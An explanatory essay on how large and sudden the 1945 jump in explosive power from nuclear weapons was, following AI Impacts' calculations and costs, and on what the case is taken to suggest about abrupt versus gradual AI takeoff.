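# Nuclear weapons as a jump in explosive power, and what the case is taken to show about AI

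## How large was the jump in explosive power in 1945, and how was it measured?

The first nuclear weapons, exploded by the United States in the summer of 1945, released thousands of times more energy per kilogram than any earlier explosive. The best chemical explosive of 1942 was slightly less than twice as powerful as TNT by weight. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki on 9 August 1945, was about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight, including its casing and machinery. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, calculated in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* (2014) that a gain of that size would have taken about seven thousand years at the pace at which explosives had improved since early gunpowder. The calculation was part of the group's wider search for sudden jumps in the history of technology.

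### Background

A chemical explosive such as gunpowder or TNT stores energy in the bonds between atoms. When it explodes, the atoms regroup into more stable molecules, most of them gases, and the energy released heats the gases so fast that they expand as a blast. The atoms' nuclei do not change.

A nuclear weapon takes its energy from the nuclei of atoms. In fission, a heavy nucleus such as that of uranium-235 or plutonium-239 splits into two lighter ones, releasing energy and a few neutrons. Those neutrons can split more nuclei, which release more neutrons, creating a chain reaction. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. The critical mass is the smallest amount of fissile material that will sustain a chain reaction, and it depends on the material's shape and density and on what surrounds it. A bomb has to assemble more than a critical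 mass very quickly and hold it together long enough for a useful share of the nuclei to split before the heat blows it apart. The first nuclear explosion came less than seven years after the discovery of fission in 1938.

AI Impacts studied this history because of a dispute over whether takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, will be abrupt or smooth. In *The Biggest Technological Leaps*, the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2015) argued that the answer determines which other evidence is worth having. People can extrapolate from how fast AI systems improve, or how fast machines replace workers, if progress is gradual, but those indicators are much less informative if it comes in a leap.

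AI Impacts looked for leaps in other technologies and offered between $50 and $500 for good historical examples, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) explains that the aim was to learn how often technologies had jumped in the past, as a starting point for expectations about AI. Nuclear weapons were one of the first two large cases on the list.

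### The relative effectiveness factor

AI Impacts measured explosive power by the relative effectiveness (RE) factor, which is the mass of TNT needed to match the explosion of one unit of mass of a given explosive, so TNT scores 1. Early gunpowder scores about 0.5, so two kilograms of it match one kilogram of TNT. Hexanitrobenzene, which AI Impacts dates to 1942, scores 1.8, and the group checked that nothing before Fat Man scored higher. The RE factor does not account for price, and the first atomic bombs were not clearly cheaper than TNT for the same energy.

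A nuclear weapon's RE factor is its yield in tonnes of TNT divided by its weight in tonnes. Fat Man had a yield of about 21 kilotons, or 21,000 tonnes of TNT, and weighed about 4.67 tonnes, so its RE factor was about 4,500. The yield is an estimate, and published values range from roughly 18 to 23 kilotons. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), in *Kilotons per kilogram*, used 20 kilotons and 4,700 kilograms, which gives a factor of about 4,300. For Little Boy, the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima, he used 15 kilotons and 4,400 kilograms, which gives about 3,400.

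Almost none of that weight was nuclear explosive. Fat Man held 6.2 kilograms of plutonium, of which a little under one kilogram underwent fission. The rest of the bomb, in Wellerstein's breakdown, included about 2,400 kilograms of ordinary high explosive to squeeze the core, a 120-kilogram shell of uranium around it, a 520-kilogram aluminium sphere and some 1,400 kilograms of outer case. A kilogram of plutonium that fissions completely releases as much energy as 19,000 tonnes of TNT, so the bomb released only about one four-thousandth as much energy per kilogram of its total weight.

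### From a ratio to a number of years

AI Impacts calls a single advance a discontinuity when it puts a measure many years ahead of its past trend, and it gives the size in years. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* illustrates the calculation with an invented example. A measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, and a new device now takes it to 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken a hundred years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts classes a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years as moderate and one of a hundred or more as large.

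That example assumes linear growth. For explosives, AI Impacts assumed exponential growth, in which the measure rises by a constant percentage each year, so it used differences between logarithms instead of plain differences. It calculated the old rate from the first and last points before the jump, which were gunpowder (0.5 in about the year 800) and hexanitrobenzene (1.8 in 1942).

growth rate = ln(1.8 ÷ 0.5) ÷ 1,142 years = 0.0011217 per year

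That is just over 0.1% a year, or one doubling every 620 years. The jump from hexanitrobenzene to Fat Man was a factor of 2,500.

size of the jump = ln(4,500 ÷ 1.8) ÷ 0.0011217 = 7.824 ÷ 0.0011217 = 6,975 years

Subtracting the three years between 1942 and 1945 makes a negligible difference, and the result rounds to the seven thousand years that AI Impacts reports.

Some accounts instead give a figure of 6,000 years, which comes from Grace's post of January 2015. According to the post, a weight of explosive that could blow up one tree stump in the year 800 could blow up more than three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. Nine thousand is 4,500 divided by 0.5, so the inputs were the same. A footnote in the post counts the doublings of the RE factor, which doubled "less than twice" in 1,100 years and then more than eleven times at once. Eleven doublings at 550 years each make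 6,050 years. Both roundings make the result too low, and without them the same history gives about 7,000 years, so the two figures do not reflect a disagreement about the facts.

### How much weight the figure can bear

The rate of progress before nuclear weapons is an average between two points. AI Impacts took its data from an online timeline of explosives and a public table of relative effectiveness (RE) factors, and it left out many improvements between 800 and 1942 because they could not change that average. The average can mislead, however, because explosives did not improve steadily. Gunpowder had no serious rival until the 1840s, when chemists made guncotton and nitroglycerin, and nitroglycerin has an RE factor of 1.54. Nearly all of the progress in the eleven centuries before the bomb came in the last of those centuries.

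AI Impacts also tried two other trends, a straight line and an exponential without the gunpowder point, and found that the jump was still more than 3,000 years. The straight line is not a real test, because it makes the jump far bigger. At 0.0011 RE points a year, explosives would have needed about four million years to reach Fat Man's level. Leaving out gunpowder is a more meaningful test. A trend that begins with nitroglycerin in 1847 puts the jump at roughly 4,760 years, because chemical explosives improved so little over the next 95 years. But if the trend begins two years earlier, in 1845, when gunpowder was still the best explosive, the old rate becomes much steeper and the jump shrinks to about 590 years. The group's methodology allows a choice like this, since it lets a researcher measure the rate from the point where a flat trend turned steep.

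The comparison also has some mismatches. It uses the weight of the complete bomb for Fat Man but only the weight of the explosive material for chemical explosives. AI Impacts notes that this modestly understates the jump, and "modestly" is fair if the comparison is with a complete conventional bomb. The British Grand Slam of 1945, one of the heaviest bombs of the war, weighed 9.9 tonnes and had the force of about 6.5 tonnes of TNT, or 0.66 times its own weight. Another mismatch overstates the jump. The RE factor of a chemical explosive describes how well it breaks things and varies with the job, while a nuclear yield counts all the energy released, of which only about half becomes blast.

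AI Impacts treats Fat Man as the first nuclear weapon, though it was the third to explode, after the Trinity test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 and Little Boy on 6 August. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes it as "not the first, but close". Trinity tested the same plutonium design as Fat Man, and Little Boy had only somewhat less explosive power for its weight.

Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results.

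| Assumption | Years ahead of the old trend |
|---|---|
| Gunpowder at 0.5, Fat Man at 4,500 | about 6,970 |
| Gunpowder at 0.55, a common value for black powder | about 7,530 |
| Little Boy (3,400) in place of Fat Man | about 6,720 |
| Only the blast, half of Fat Man's energy | about 6,350 |
| Grand Slam, a complete bomb, in place of hexanitrobenzene as the last chemical score | about 7,870 |
| Only the weight of Fat Man's plutonium | about 12,900 |
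| Trend from nitroglycerin in 1847 | about 4,760 |
| Trend from gunpowder in 1845 | about 590 |

Uncertainty about Fat Man's score has little effect on the estimate of seven thousand years. Because the scale is logarithmic, an error of a factor of two in the score would change the estimate by only one doubling, or 620 years. Uncertainty about the earlier trend matters much more, so the figure is best read as a rough indication of the jump's scale rather than a measurement accurate to the nearest thousand years.

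It is much easier to establish that there was a jump than to measure its size. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judges the past trend clear enough that the departure from it can't be explained by noise or sparse data. Grace judged the nuclear case robust, and it is hard to see why anyone would disagree. In more than 1,100 years, no explosive had reached twice the power of TNT, and even the least favourable row in the table puts the bomb centuries ahead of the earlier trend.

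### After 1945

The RE factor kept growing faster after 1945 than it had before the bomb. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) puts the best explosive at less than twice the power of TNT by weight in 1940, 4,500 times in 1945 and five million times by 1960. The last figure fits the B-41, an American hydrogen bomb that went into production in September 1960. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *The B-41 (Mk-41) Bomb*, it had a yield of 25 megatons (25 million tonnes of TNT) and weighed 10,670 pounds (4.84 tonnes), which gives an RE factor of about 5.2 million.

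The record rose more than a thousandfold again between Fat Man and the B-41. That is ten doublings in fifteen years, or one about every eighteen months, compared with one every six centuries before the war. At the pre-war rate, this rise would have taken 6,300 years, nearly as long as the jump of 1945 would have taken.

Designers raised explosive power for a given weight in two ways. They got more energy from fission while cutting the weight of the rest of the weapon, and they added fusion, the joining of light nuclei, which produced the highest figures. Theodore Taylor, a weapon designer quoted by Wellerstein, wrote in 1987 that warheads using fission alone had ranged from about 500 to about 100,000 times the power of TNT for their weight. Lithium deuteride, the usual fusion fuel, releases the energy of about 50,000 tonnes of TNT for each kilogram that fuses, nearly three times as much as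 uranium-235 releases when it splits.

Even if the first bomb in 1945 had been only 500 times as powerful as TNT, the low end of Taylor's range for fission warheads, it would still have been about five thousand years ahead of the long-term trend.

The rapid growth in explosive power per unit of weight ended almost as soon as the B-41 appeared. Taylor put the best ratio achieved at about six million times that of TNT, barely above the B-41's 1960 record. He thought this was close to the practical limit, because a weapon always flies apart before all its fuel has reacted. American officials believed in 1962 that they might manage about eleven million with a 50-megaton bomb weighing only 4.5 tonnes, but the United States never fielded one. By then the armed forces had less need for a higher ratio, because more accurate missiles could use smaller warheads. When Wellerstein wrote in 2013, the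 weapons in the American stockpile ranged from about 100,000 to three million times the power of TNT, weight for weight, all below the B-41's record.

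## Why was the jump so large, and did explosions also become cheaper?

Chemical explosives improved so little in eleven centuries because chemistry limits how much energy they can store. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, compared the energy that various materials store per kilogram. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules and gunpowder 3. Wood (16.2) and petrol (44.4) store more, but they burn with oxygen from the air, while an explosive has to carry its own. Compressed hydrogen stores 142, the most of any chemical fuel in the comparison.

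The next material up is tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, whose decay releases about 584,000 megajoules per kilogram. It releases that energy over years, so it can't replace an explosive. If all of it splits, uranium releases about 80.6 million megajoules per kilogram, roughly 17.5 million times as much as TNT. No material falls between the best chemical fuel and the weakest nuclear source, which differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

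Grace attributes the jump to the fact that chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force, which holds electrons to atoms, while nuclear reactions draw on the much stronger force that binds the nucleus. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued similarly in *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* that physics allows only a few kinds of potential energy, each with its own density, so an inventor can't choose a density in between.

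### How much of the gap the first bombs used

One ton of TNT is defined as 4.184 billion joules, according to physics.info's *Nuclear Weapons*. By that measure, a kilogram of fully split uranium equals about 19,300 tons. Wellerstein used a lower figure of 17,000 tons for a bomb. Part of the difference is heat from the slow decay of the fragments, which a reactor can collect but which comes too late to add to an explosion.

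A bomb made entirely of uranium, all of which split, would thus have had an RE factor of about 17 million. Little Boy's was about 3,400 because only a little under 0.9 of its 4,400 kilograms split, about 1.3% of its uranium and 0.02% of its total weight.

17,000,000 × 0.0002 = 3,400

Apart from the uranium that split, all of Little Boy's weight was equipment or unspent fuel. On the logarithmic scale that AI Impacts used, this extra weight removed about half of the jump that physics made possible, and later designers recovered most of what was lost. Little Boy could have split far less uranium and still released more energy per kilogram than any chemical explosive. Splitting about a quarter of a gram would have matched the bomb's weight in TNT.

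### Could the first bomb have been feeble?

A large gap in the available energy does not guarantee that the first device will be a large jump in power. Grace's counterexample was the fastest cars. Turbojets can push a car much faster than piston engines can, but the first jet cars to overtake piston-engined cars were only slightly faster, and then improved at a steeper rate. Nuclear weapons might have started the same way, with a device about as strong as a weak chemical explosive, followed by rapid improvement.

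Grace thought the critical mass ruled this out, because a bomb with less than that does not explode and a bomb with more is already powerful. On this argument, people could have known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on them every year without ever seeing a bomb slightly better than TNT before they had a powerful one. Grace called these guesses "pretty speculative". AI Impacts put less weight on the critical mass, and wrote that at face value the jump came from the energy gap and not from the chain reaction.

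Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on technology, objected in a comment on Grace's post that nuclear explosions can be almost arbitrarily small. A chain reaction that starts too early blows the material apart before it has released much energy, a failure known as a fizzle. One North Korean test was so weak that outsiders could not rule out a fizzle, or even a tunnel full of ordinary explosives. The United States also built small weapons on purpose. The Davy Crockett, a warhead fired from a portable launcher, had a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Gwern put that at less than half the power of a mine the British exploded on the Somme in 1916.

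A reply beneath the comment pointed out that Grace's claim was about explosive power per unit of weight, and that the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons on that measure. Its warhead weighed about 23 kilograms, which gives an RE factor of over 400. It also entered service only in 1961, after sixteen years of further development. Wellerstein found that American designers generally had to sacrifice efficiency to make very light weapons, and that these were almost the only later weapons as inefficient as Little Boy and Fat Man. Even a fizzle would probably have been a large jump. A bomb of Fat Man's weight that yielded only 500 tons would have been about a hundred times as powerful as the same weight of TNT.

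Gwern was therefore right that weak nuclear explosions are possible, but the examples show only that Grace put the point too strongly, and they barely weaken the case for a jump in power per kilogram. The reply also asked whether a weak device would have been significantly easier for the United States to make in the 1940s. If a small explosion takes as much effort as a large one, nobody has a reason to build the small one first, and weak bombs might as well be impossible. Nobody in the discussion answered the question, though Gwern suggested that weak bombs had no appeal because uranium and plutonium were so scarce and full-strength bombs were so easy by comparison.

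### Why the first version was usable

Rick Korzekwa, another AI Impacts researcher, put more weight on the circumstances of the project. Korzekwa looked at major inventions and found that the first version is almost always terrible. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic barely succeeded, and the first laser had little practical use. Builders who only want to show that something works can ignore most of what would make it practical, and building the crude version teaches them how to make a better one.

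Nuclear weapons were the clearest exception that Korzekwa knew of. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them, had to produce a usable weapon quickly and in secret, with extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Korzekwa argued that without those constraints, it would probably have been easier to build at least one test device that was useless as a weapon.

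A commenter objected that Little Boy was a crude prototype, heavy, simple and inefficient, yet still far more powerful than any conventional bomb. Korzekwa agreed but replied that it contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, which was a strong reason to avoid trial and error. Korzekwa estimated that the laser's physical advantage over other light sources was at least as large as the nuclear advantage over chemical explosives, but early laser builders could afford to make a poor laser because another attempt cost little.

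Korzekwa's imagined prototype would have been much larger and heavier, too big for an aircraft, but its yield would not have been much lower. The extra weight would have reduced its RE factor. Even so, a 100-tonne device with a yield of 20,000 tons would have had an RE factor of 200. A real example is the hydrogen device the United States tested in 1952, which weighed about 74 tonnes with its refrigeration equipment, too much for any bomber to carry. Its yield was 10.4 megatons, so it was still about 140,000 times as powerful as TNT by weight.

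Scarcity, haste and secrecy help explain why the first nuclear explosive was also a working weapon, but they explain much less of the jump in power per kilogram. The energy gap between nuclear and chemical explosives made that jump likely under almost any programme.

Grace doubted that the enormous sums the United States spent during the war caused the jump in explosive power, and suggested that the causation ran partly the other way. If nuclear weapons could only be powerful, and powerful weapons were worth a great deal, then a country at war had reason to pay heavily to get them sooner. It might keep paying for speed until the new weapons were no better value than the old ones. That would explain another of Grace's findings, that the first atomic bombs cost about as much as the TNT they replaced.

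### The price of a ton of TNT

Energy per kilogram matters when a bomb has to be lifted into the air. A government that just wants large explosions might care more about energy per dollar, and AI Impacts also looked for a jump in that measure. It converted every price to 2014 dollars and divided it by explosive energy.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent (2014 dollars) |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, priced around 1920 | $5,600 |
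| TNT, priced around 1920 | $10,400 |
| Early atomic bomb, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Early atomic bomb, average including development | $111,000 |
| American plan of 2013 for 3,000 weapons | $400 |

TNT cost 44 cents a pound, which is $5.20 in 2014 dollars, or $10,400 per 2,000-pound ton. Ammonium nitrate cost much less by weight, but AI Impacts put its power at only 42% of TNT's, so its price advantage is smaller for the same explosive power. The atomic bomb's $25 million cost is $335 million in 2014 dollars, which AI Impacts divided by 20,000 tons of TNT equivalent. The average figure divides about $20 billion of project costs among the nine bombs that the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests. The modern figure is very rough, since some of the 3,000 weapons may be refurbished old ones.

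On these numbers, explosive energy from the early bombs was no cheaper than before. AI Impacts concluded that the bombs did not clearly make explosive energy cheaper, let alone suddenly, and warned that the evidence was weak. It also lacked a long series of earlier prices, so even if the bombs had been cheap, it could not have calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate the drop in price equalled.

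The TNT price is an awkward basis for a comparison with 1945. AI Impacts dates it to 1920, but the hearings it cites were about a 1918 appropriations bill. American consumer prices rose by about a third between those years, so converting from 1918 would put TNT at roughly $13,800 a ton in 2014 dollars. By the start of the Second World War, TNT was much cheaper, at 15 cents a pound according to the magazine Appalachian Places, or about $5,000 a ton in 2014 dollars. Explosive energy from the atomic bomb still cost more than from TNT, by about a fifth at the 1918 price and more than threefold at the later one.

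The $25 million for a bomb comes from an anecdote. Charles Sweeney, the pilot who dropped Fat Man on Nagasaki, reportedly gave that figure when an admiral asked him before take-off how much the weapon cost. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, compared this with $21 million for the equivalent TNT but described the bomb as a 200-kiloton weapon, which must be a slip for 20 kilotons. At 44 cents a pound, $21 million buys about 21,600 tonnes of TNT, almost exactly Fat Man's yield. The TNT for 200 kilotons would have cost more than $190 million, which would have made the atomic bomb nearly eight times cheaper.

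J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bombs, expected costs to be much lower than Sweeney's figure. In late 1945 he estimated that the price of a bomb should fall to around $1 million with the existing factories. That would be about $670 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, a small fraction of the price of TNT. The finding that early bombs were no cheaper than TNT therefore applies, at best, to the first few.

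### The price of destroying a target

AI Impacts compared the cost of a complete atomic bomb with that of bare explosive, leaving out the casing, the aircraft and the crew. It acknowledges on its page that it left out the casing, and Grace conceded that one plane could replace many and that planes and crews seemed to cost much more than bombs. Oppenheimer's testimony to a Senate committee in December 1945, which the bookseller Ptak (2019) reprinted, suggests how much these omissions matter. Oppenheimer cited a figure of $10 for every pound of explosive the United States had delivered to the enemy. He did not know whether the figure was reliable but thought it "surely not a crazy one".

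At that rate, the explosive itself, at 15 to 44 cents a pound, was less than 5% of the cost of conventional bombing. Delivering 20,000 tons would have cost $400 million, sixteen times Sweeney's price for an atomic bomb. In 2014 dollars, the rate is nearly $270,000 a ton, more than twice AI Impacts' average for the early atomic bombs, even though that average includes the whole development programme. An atomic bomb also had to be delivered, but it needed only one aircraft to carry it.

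Oppenheimer told the senators that atomic weapons were more than 100 times cheaper for the same tonnage and 10 to 100 times cheaper for the same area destroyed. The advantage is smaller for area because a large explosion wastes energy on the places nearest to it. The radius of destruction grows roughly with the cube root of the energy, so 20,000 perfectly spaced one-ton bombs would destroy about 27 times as much area as one 20,000-ton explosion, though real bombing raids fell far short of perfect spacing.

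The physicist William Shockley had made a similar calculation in a paper from late 1945, described in Ptak (2008), *William Shockley on the Economics of the “Atomic Bomb Art”*. Shockley put the cost of destruction at about $600,000 per square mile by atomic bomb and $6.5 million by conventional bombing. His overall range was also 10 to 100 times, so the two men's estimates may not be independent.

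Both depend on a low price for the bomb. Little Boy destroyed roughly 4.5 square miles of Hiroshima, so at $600,000 per square mile the bomb would have cost less than $3 million. A $25 million bomb would have cost about $5.6 million per square mile, hardly cheaper than conventional bombing. Oppenheimer said he did not know the exact cost and could not have disclosed it if he had. It is therefore plausible that destruction became at least ten times cheaper in 1945, but the surviving figures are not enough to establish it.

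Christiano compared the cost per death of atomic bombs and firebombing. He took a firebombing cost of about £5,000 per death from a thesis on the bombing campaigns, tentatively converted it to $10,000, and assumed that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. On that basis, he judged the wartime atomic bombs competitive with firebombing even with the full cost of the Manhattan Project included. He estimated that atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper by 1950, when the United States had more than 100 of them. A larger stockpile spreads the development cost over more bombs. AI Impacts' $20 billion figure for development, divided among a hundred 20-kiloton bombs, adds only $10,000 per ton of TNT equivalent.

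Christiano offered these as rough numbers and invited corrections. The assumed death toll is towards the high end of estimates for Hiroshima and above most estimates for Nagasaki. If he is right, nuclear weapons overtook the older methods on cost within about five years of their first use. That is fast for military technology, but the change took several years, whereas energy per kilogram rose in a single step.

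One commenter on Christiano's post rejected cost per ton as a measure and proposed the time needed to destroy a target instead. The commenter argued that cost per ton treats dollars and TNT as interchangeable, when a war planner cannot trade them freely. Conventional bombing had delivered more destructive power in total than the two atomic bombs, but over whole campaigns, while each atomic attack took a single mission.

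Some American air force officers said publicly in 1945 that two days of routine bombing could have done the same damage to Hiroshima. That would have taken about 500 bomber flights. With atomic bombs, 500 flights could have destroyed hundreds of cities. The United States could foresee this capacity in 1945 but did not yet have enough bombs to use it. A comparison of prices per ton leaves out this change, because no amount of money spent on TNT would have let one aircraft destroy a city.

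### Features and overall value

Nuclear power used the same gap in energy density, but Christiano did not think it had caused a major discontinuity. He argued that wars are unusually sensitive to energy density. The weight of fuel matters less to a power station, which sells electricity and doesn't have to carry its fuel to a target.

AI Impacts found a similar contrast across all the technologies it studied. Grace distinguished features, which are desirable but not the main point of an activity, from performance and from overall value, which also accounts for cost. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, including doubtful ones, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. For discontinuities equal to at least a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, the averages were 2 and 0.3.

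The collection included only three measures of overall value. None showed a discontinuity, but Grace noted that overall value is particularly hard to measure, so the researchers could more easily have missed one. They also looked for trends that people suspected of jumping, and features may be over-represented because they are easier to measure. Grace guessed that progress is generally smoother on measures closer to what people care about. She suspected that the opposite might be true of nuclear weapons, with the full cost of an attack, including planes and crews, changing more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

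## Does the nuclear case make a sudden jump in AI more likely?

People have drawn two arguments about AI from nuclear weapons, and the two are easy to confuse. The pile argument compares an AI that improves itself to a nuclear reactor, where a tiny change determines whether a reaction dies out or keeps growing. It concerns what happens inside one machine, perhaps within minutes. The trend argument is that explosive power jumped in 1945, so AI might jump too. This argument is based on a technology's record over centuries.

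### Fermi's pile

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, made the pile argument in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). His example was the first reactor, a "pile" of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built under the stands of a Chicago sports ground in 1942. Its behaviour depended on the multiplication factor, k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi calculated that the pile would reach k = 1 between its 56th and 57th layers.

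On 2 December, with the 57th layer finished, the team pulled out the last control rod in stages. After each stage the radiation rose and then levelled off, as Fermi had predicted. After the final pull, of twelve inches, it kept rising, doubling every two minutes for 28 minutes, an increase of about 16,000 times. This happened with k at only 1.0006; at 0.9994, the radiation would have levelled off again.

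Yudkowsky suggested that AI might have a similar threshold. If each improvement an AI makes to itself leads on average to more than one further improvement of the same value, progress sustains itself, and otherwise it dies out. He called the analogy inexact because a nuclear pile repeats the same event, while an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice and has to invent a new one each time.

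The analogy also needs an assumption about speed. At k = 1.0006, a reaction takes about 1,155 generations to double. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes because each generation took about a tenth of a second. If one round of AI improvement took a month, doubling at the same k would take 96 years. Crossing the threshold produces a sudden change only if the rounds are very short or k goes well above 1. Yudkowsky expects AI to think far faster than people, which would shorten the rounds, but the pile is not evidence for that claim.

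Yudkowsky returned to reactors in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares. This time he and Soares use a reactor to illustrate narrow margins, and their argument does not rely on the jump in explosive power. In a uranium reactor, roughly 0.65% of the neutrons come out late, as the fragments of split atoms decay. While k is less than about 0.65% above 1, the reaction needs those late neutrons to grow, so it grows slowly enough for people to control. Beyond that, it grows too fast to control. Fermi knew this and stopped at a k of 1.0006. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that his understanding prevented a disaster, since the pile had few other safeguards, and that nobody understands AI nearly as well.

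### What the pile does not explain

Grace argued in 2015 that the pile argument does not support the trend argument. A critical mass explains why a lump of uranium goes so quickly from inert to violent, but not why nuclear weapons were thousands of times as powerful as TNT, because older explosives also relied on chain reactions. The source of the energy changed in 1945, and Grace saw "no obvious analog in AI" for the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

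She is right about older explosives, at least in a broad sense of "chain reaction". In TNT, a shock wave sets off each layer of material, which drives the wave into the next. Explosives also have a threshold, since a stick that is too thin will not detonate along its length. Chemical explosives had self-sustaining reactions and thresholds for centuries without any jump in power on the scale of 1945.

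Grace also considered whether the jump occurred because bombs need a critical mass, which prevented weak early versions. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until after the discovery of fission in 1938. Even if weak bombs had come first and improved steadily, the whole rise would have taken less than seven years, with each year bringing about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. The need for a critical mass could therefore explain only a tiny part of the break in the trend.

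That settles the question for explosives, but it is less reassuring about AI. A steady rise to Fat Man's level between 1938 and 1945 would have meant a doubling about every seven months. It would still look vertical on a chart of eleven centuries, but governments would have had several years to learn from weaker bombs. The dispute about AI takeoff is largely about whether people will have similar years to learn from weaker systems. A threshold could greatly affect warning time even if it adds almost nothing to the size of a jump.

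Yudkowsky offers the difference between chimpanzees and humans as the missing counterpart to the energy gap. He estimates that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but less than 10% of the human impact on the world, and concludes that a small change in design can bring a huge gain in ability. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for science or technology, whereas AI developers aim directly at usefulness and will make such gains as early as they can.

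Christiano's reply doesn't remove the gap, but it suggests that a deliberate search might cross it in smaller steps. The nuclear case differs because no chemist could have found a fuel halfway between TNT and uranium, however hard they searched, whereas several intermediate species lived between the ancestors we share with chimpanzees and modern humans.

### The exchange of 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this online in September 2021, starting from an essay in which Christiano had predicted a gradual takeoff. He expected the world economy to double over four years before it ever doubled in one. He also expected AI that is mediocre at improving itself to come before AI that is great at it.

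Yudkowsky answered that a k of 0.999 and a k of 1.001 lead to very different results, and that the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour. He accepted that every invention has precursors. An hour before Fermi's pile went critical, there was an almost critical pile, but it produced hardly any power. Similarly, he said, a year before Bitcoin nobody had built a cryptocurrency with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions, "let alone a preatomic bomb". His list of inventions that seemed to come out of nowhere included fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go.

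Christiano expected AI to double the speed of the whole field's progress at some point, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. He thought AI would overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were, and he saw no reason this would happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds. If one system could take off in a day, an earlier one could have taken off in a month, and would already have done so.

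The physics of the pile partly supports him. A pile below the threshold still multiplies the stray neutrons that enter it, by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − k). That is twofold at k = 0.5, tenfold at 0.9 and nearly 1,700-fold at 0.9994. If human researchers take the place of the stray neutrons, an AI at k = 0.9 would already make research ten times as productive, before it could do without people. The pile argument therefore implies a period of visible acceleration before the threshold, but it doesn't establish how long that period would last, which is the two men's main disagreement.

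Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagreed about whether heavy investment would make a jump in AI less likely. Yudkowsky pointed out that the first nuclear reactor and bomb were odd prototypes on the edge of a vast field of military research. He argued that investors could likewise put a trillion dollars into AI while the decisive idea remained outside the mainstream with little funding. Christiano thought that large jumps come when few people are working on a problem, and that heavy investment in AI would make progress more gradual.

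The post *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* makes the same point more generally. Technologies usually improve smoothly, and exceptions occur either when few people are trying, as with early flight, or when the physics allows nothing in between, as with the bomb. Its account of the bomb is shaky, because it says the Manhattan Project depended on Monte Carlo simulations of the implosion, a method mathematicians developed only after the war. Its conclusion about AI is still sound. Self-improvement makes progress fast, but it causes a jump only if an AI below some level of ability can't usefully improve itself at all.

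Christiano's earlier post on the bomb had given the same explanation for its jump in energy, so he already accepted it as an exception.

### Trading analogies

Scott Alexander summarised the debate on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He complained that both men kept slipping into "reference class tennis", in which one side says that AI will develop slowly because it resembles the Industrial Revolution, and the other replies that it will develop quickly because it resembles the atomic bomb. There are so many possible comparisons that either side can reach any conclusion.

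Alexander also doubted the pile argument. Neutrons escape from a pile, but he saw nothing similar in AI, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already "critical" in some sense. The most likely counterpart to escaping neutrons is that good ideas get harder to find. If each discovery makes the next one much harder, progress slows down. Alexander considers this effect too, as a contest between harder problems and smarter researchers. That is a more useful way to think about self-improvement than a single threshold, because people can measure both sides.

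Yudkowsky and Christiano later found one prediction they disagreed on. Yudkowsky gave AI a somewhat better chance than Christiano did of winning the International Mathematical Olympiad by the middle of the decade. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. Alexander had written that a win should move people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. A slight shift seems right, because the results showed that progress was faster than Christiano expected but didn't show that it came in a jump.

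The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reject the comparison altogether. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. The bomb had clearly worked, and it immediately affected the war and world politics. Kapoor and Narayanan expect no such moment for AGI, because businesses and institutions take decades to adopt a new technology.

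Their argument is about AI's effects, so it leaves open whether AI's abilities could jump. They also concede they could be wrong about self-improvement, which might bring "some discontinuities in impact".

### How often technologies jump

A count of past cases is less open to cherry-picking than a single analogy. Grace and her colleagues studied 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the previous rate. These included the nuclear bomb, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the first intercontinental missile. About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and on average these jumps accounted for 14% of a trend's total progress.

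Large jumps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, which gives a trend roughly a 2% chance of one in twenty years. That is probably too high for a typical technology, because the researchers chose many of the trends after people suggested that they seemed to contain jumps. The bomb is one of the ten jumps behind this estimate, so leaving it out would lower the estimate by about a tenth, much less than its fame suggests.

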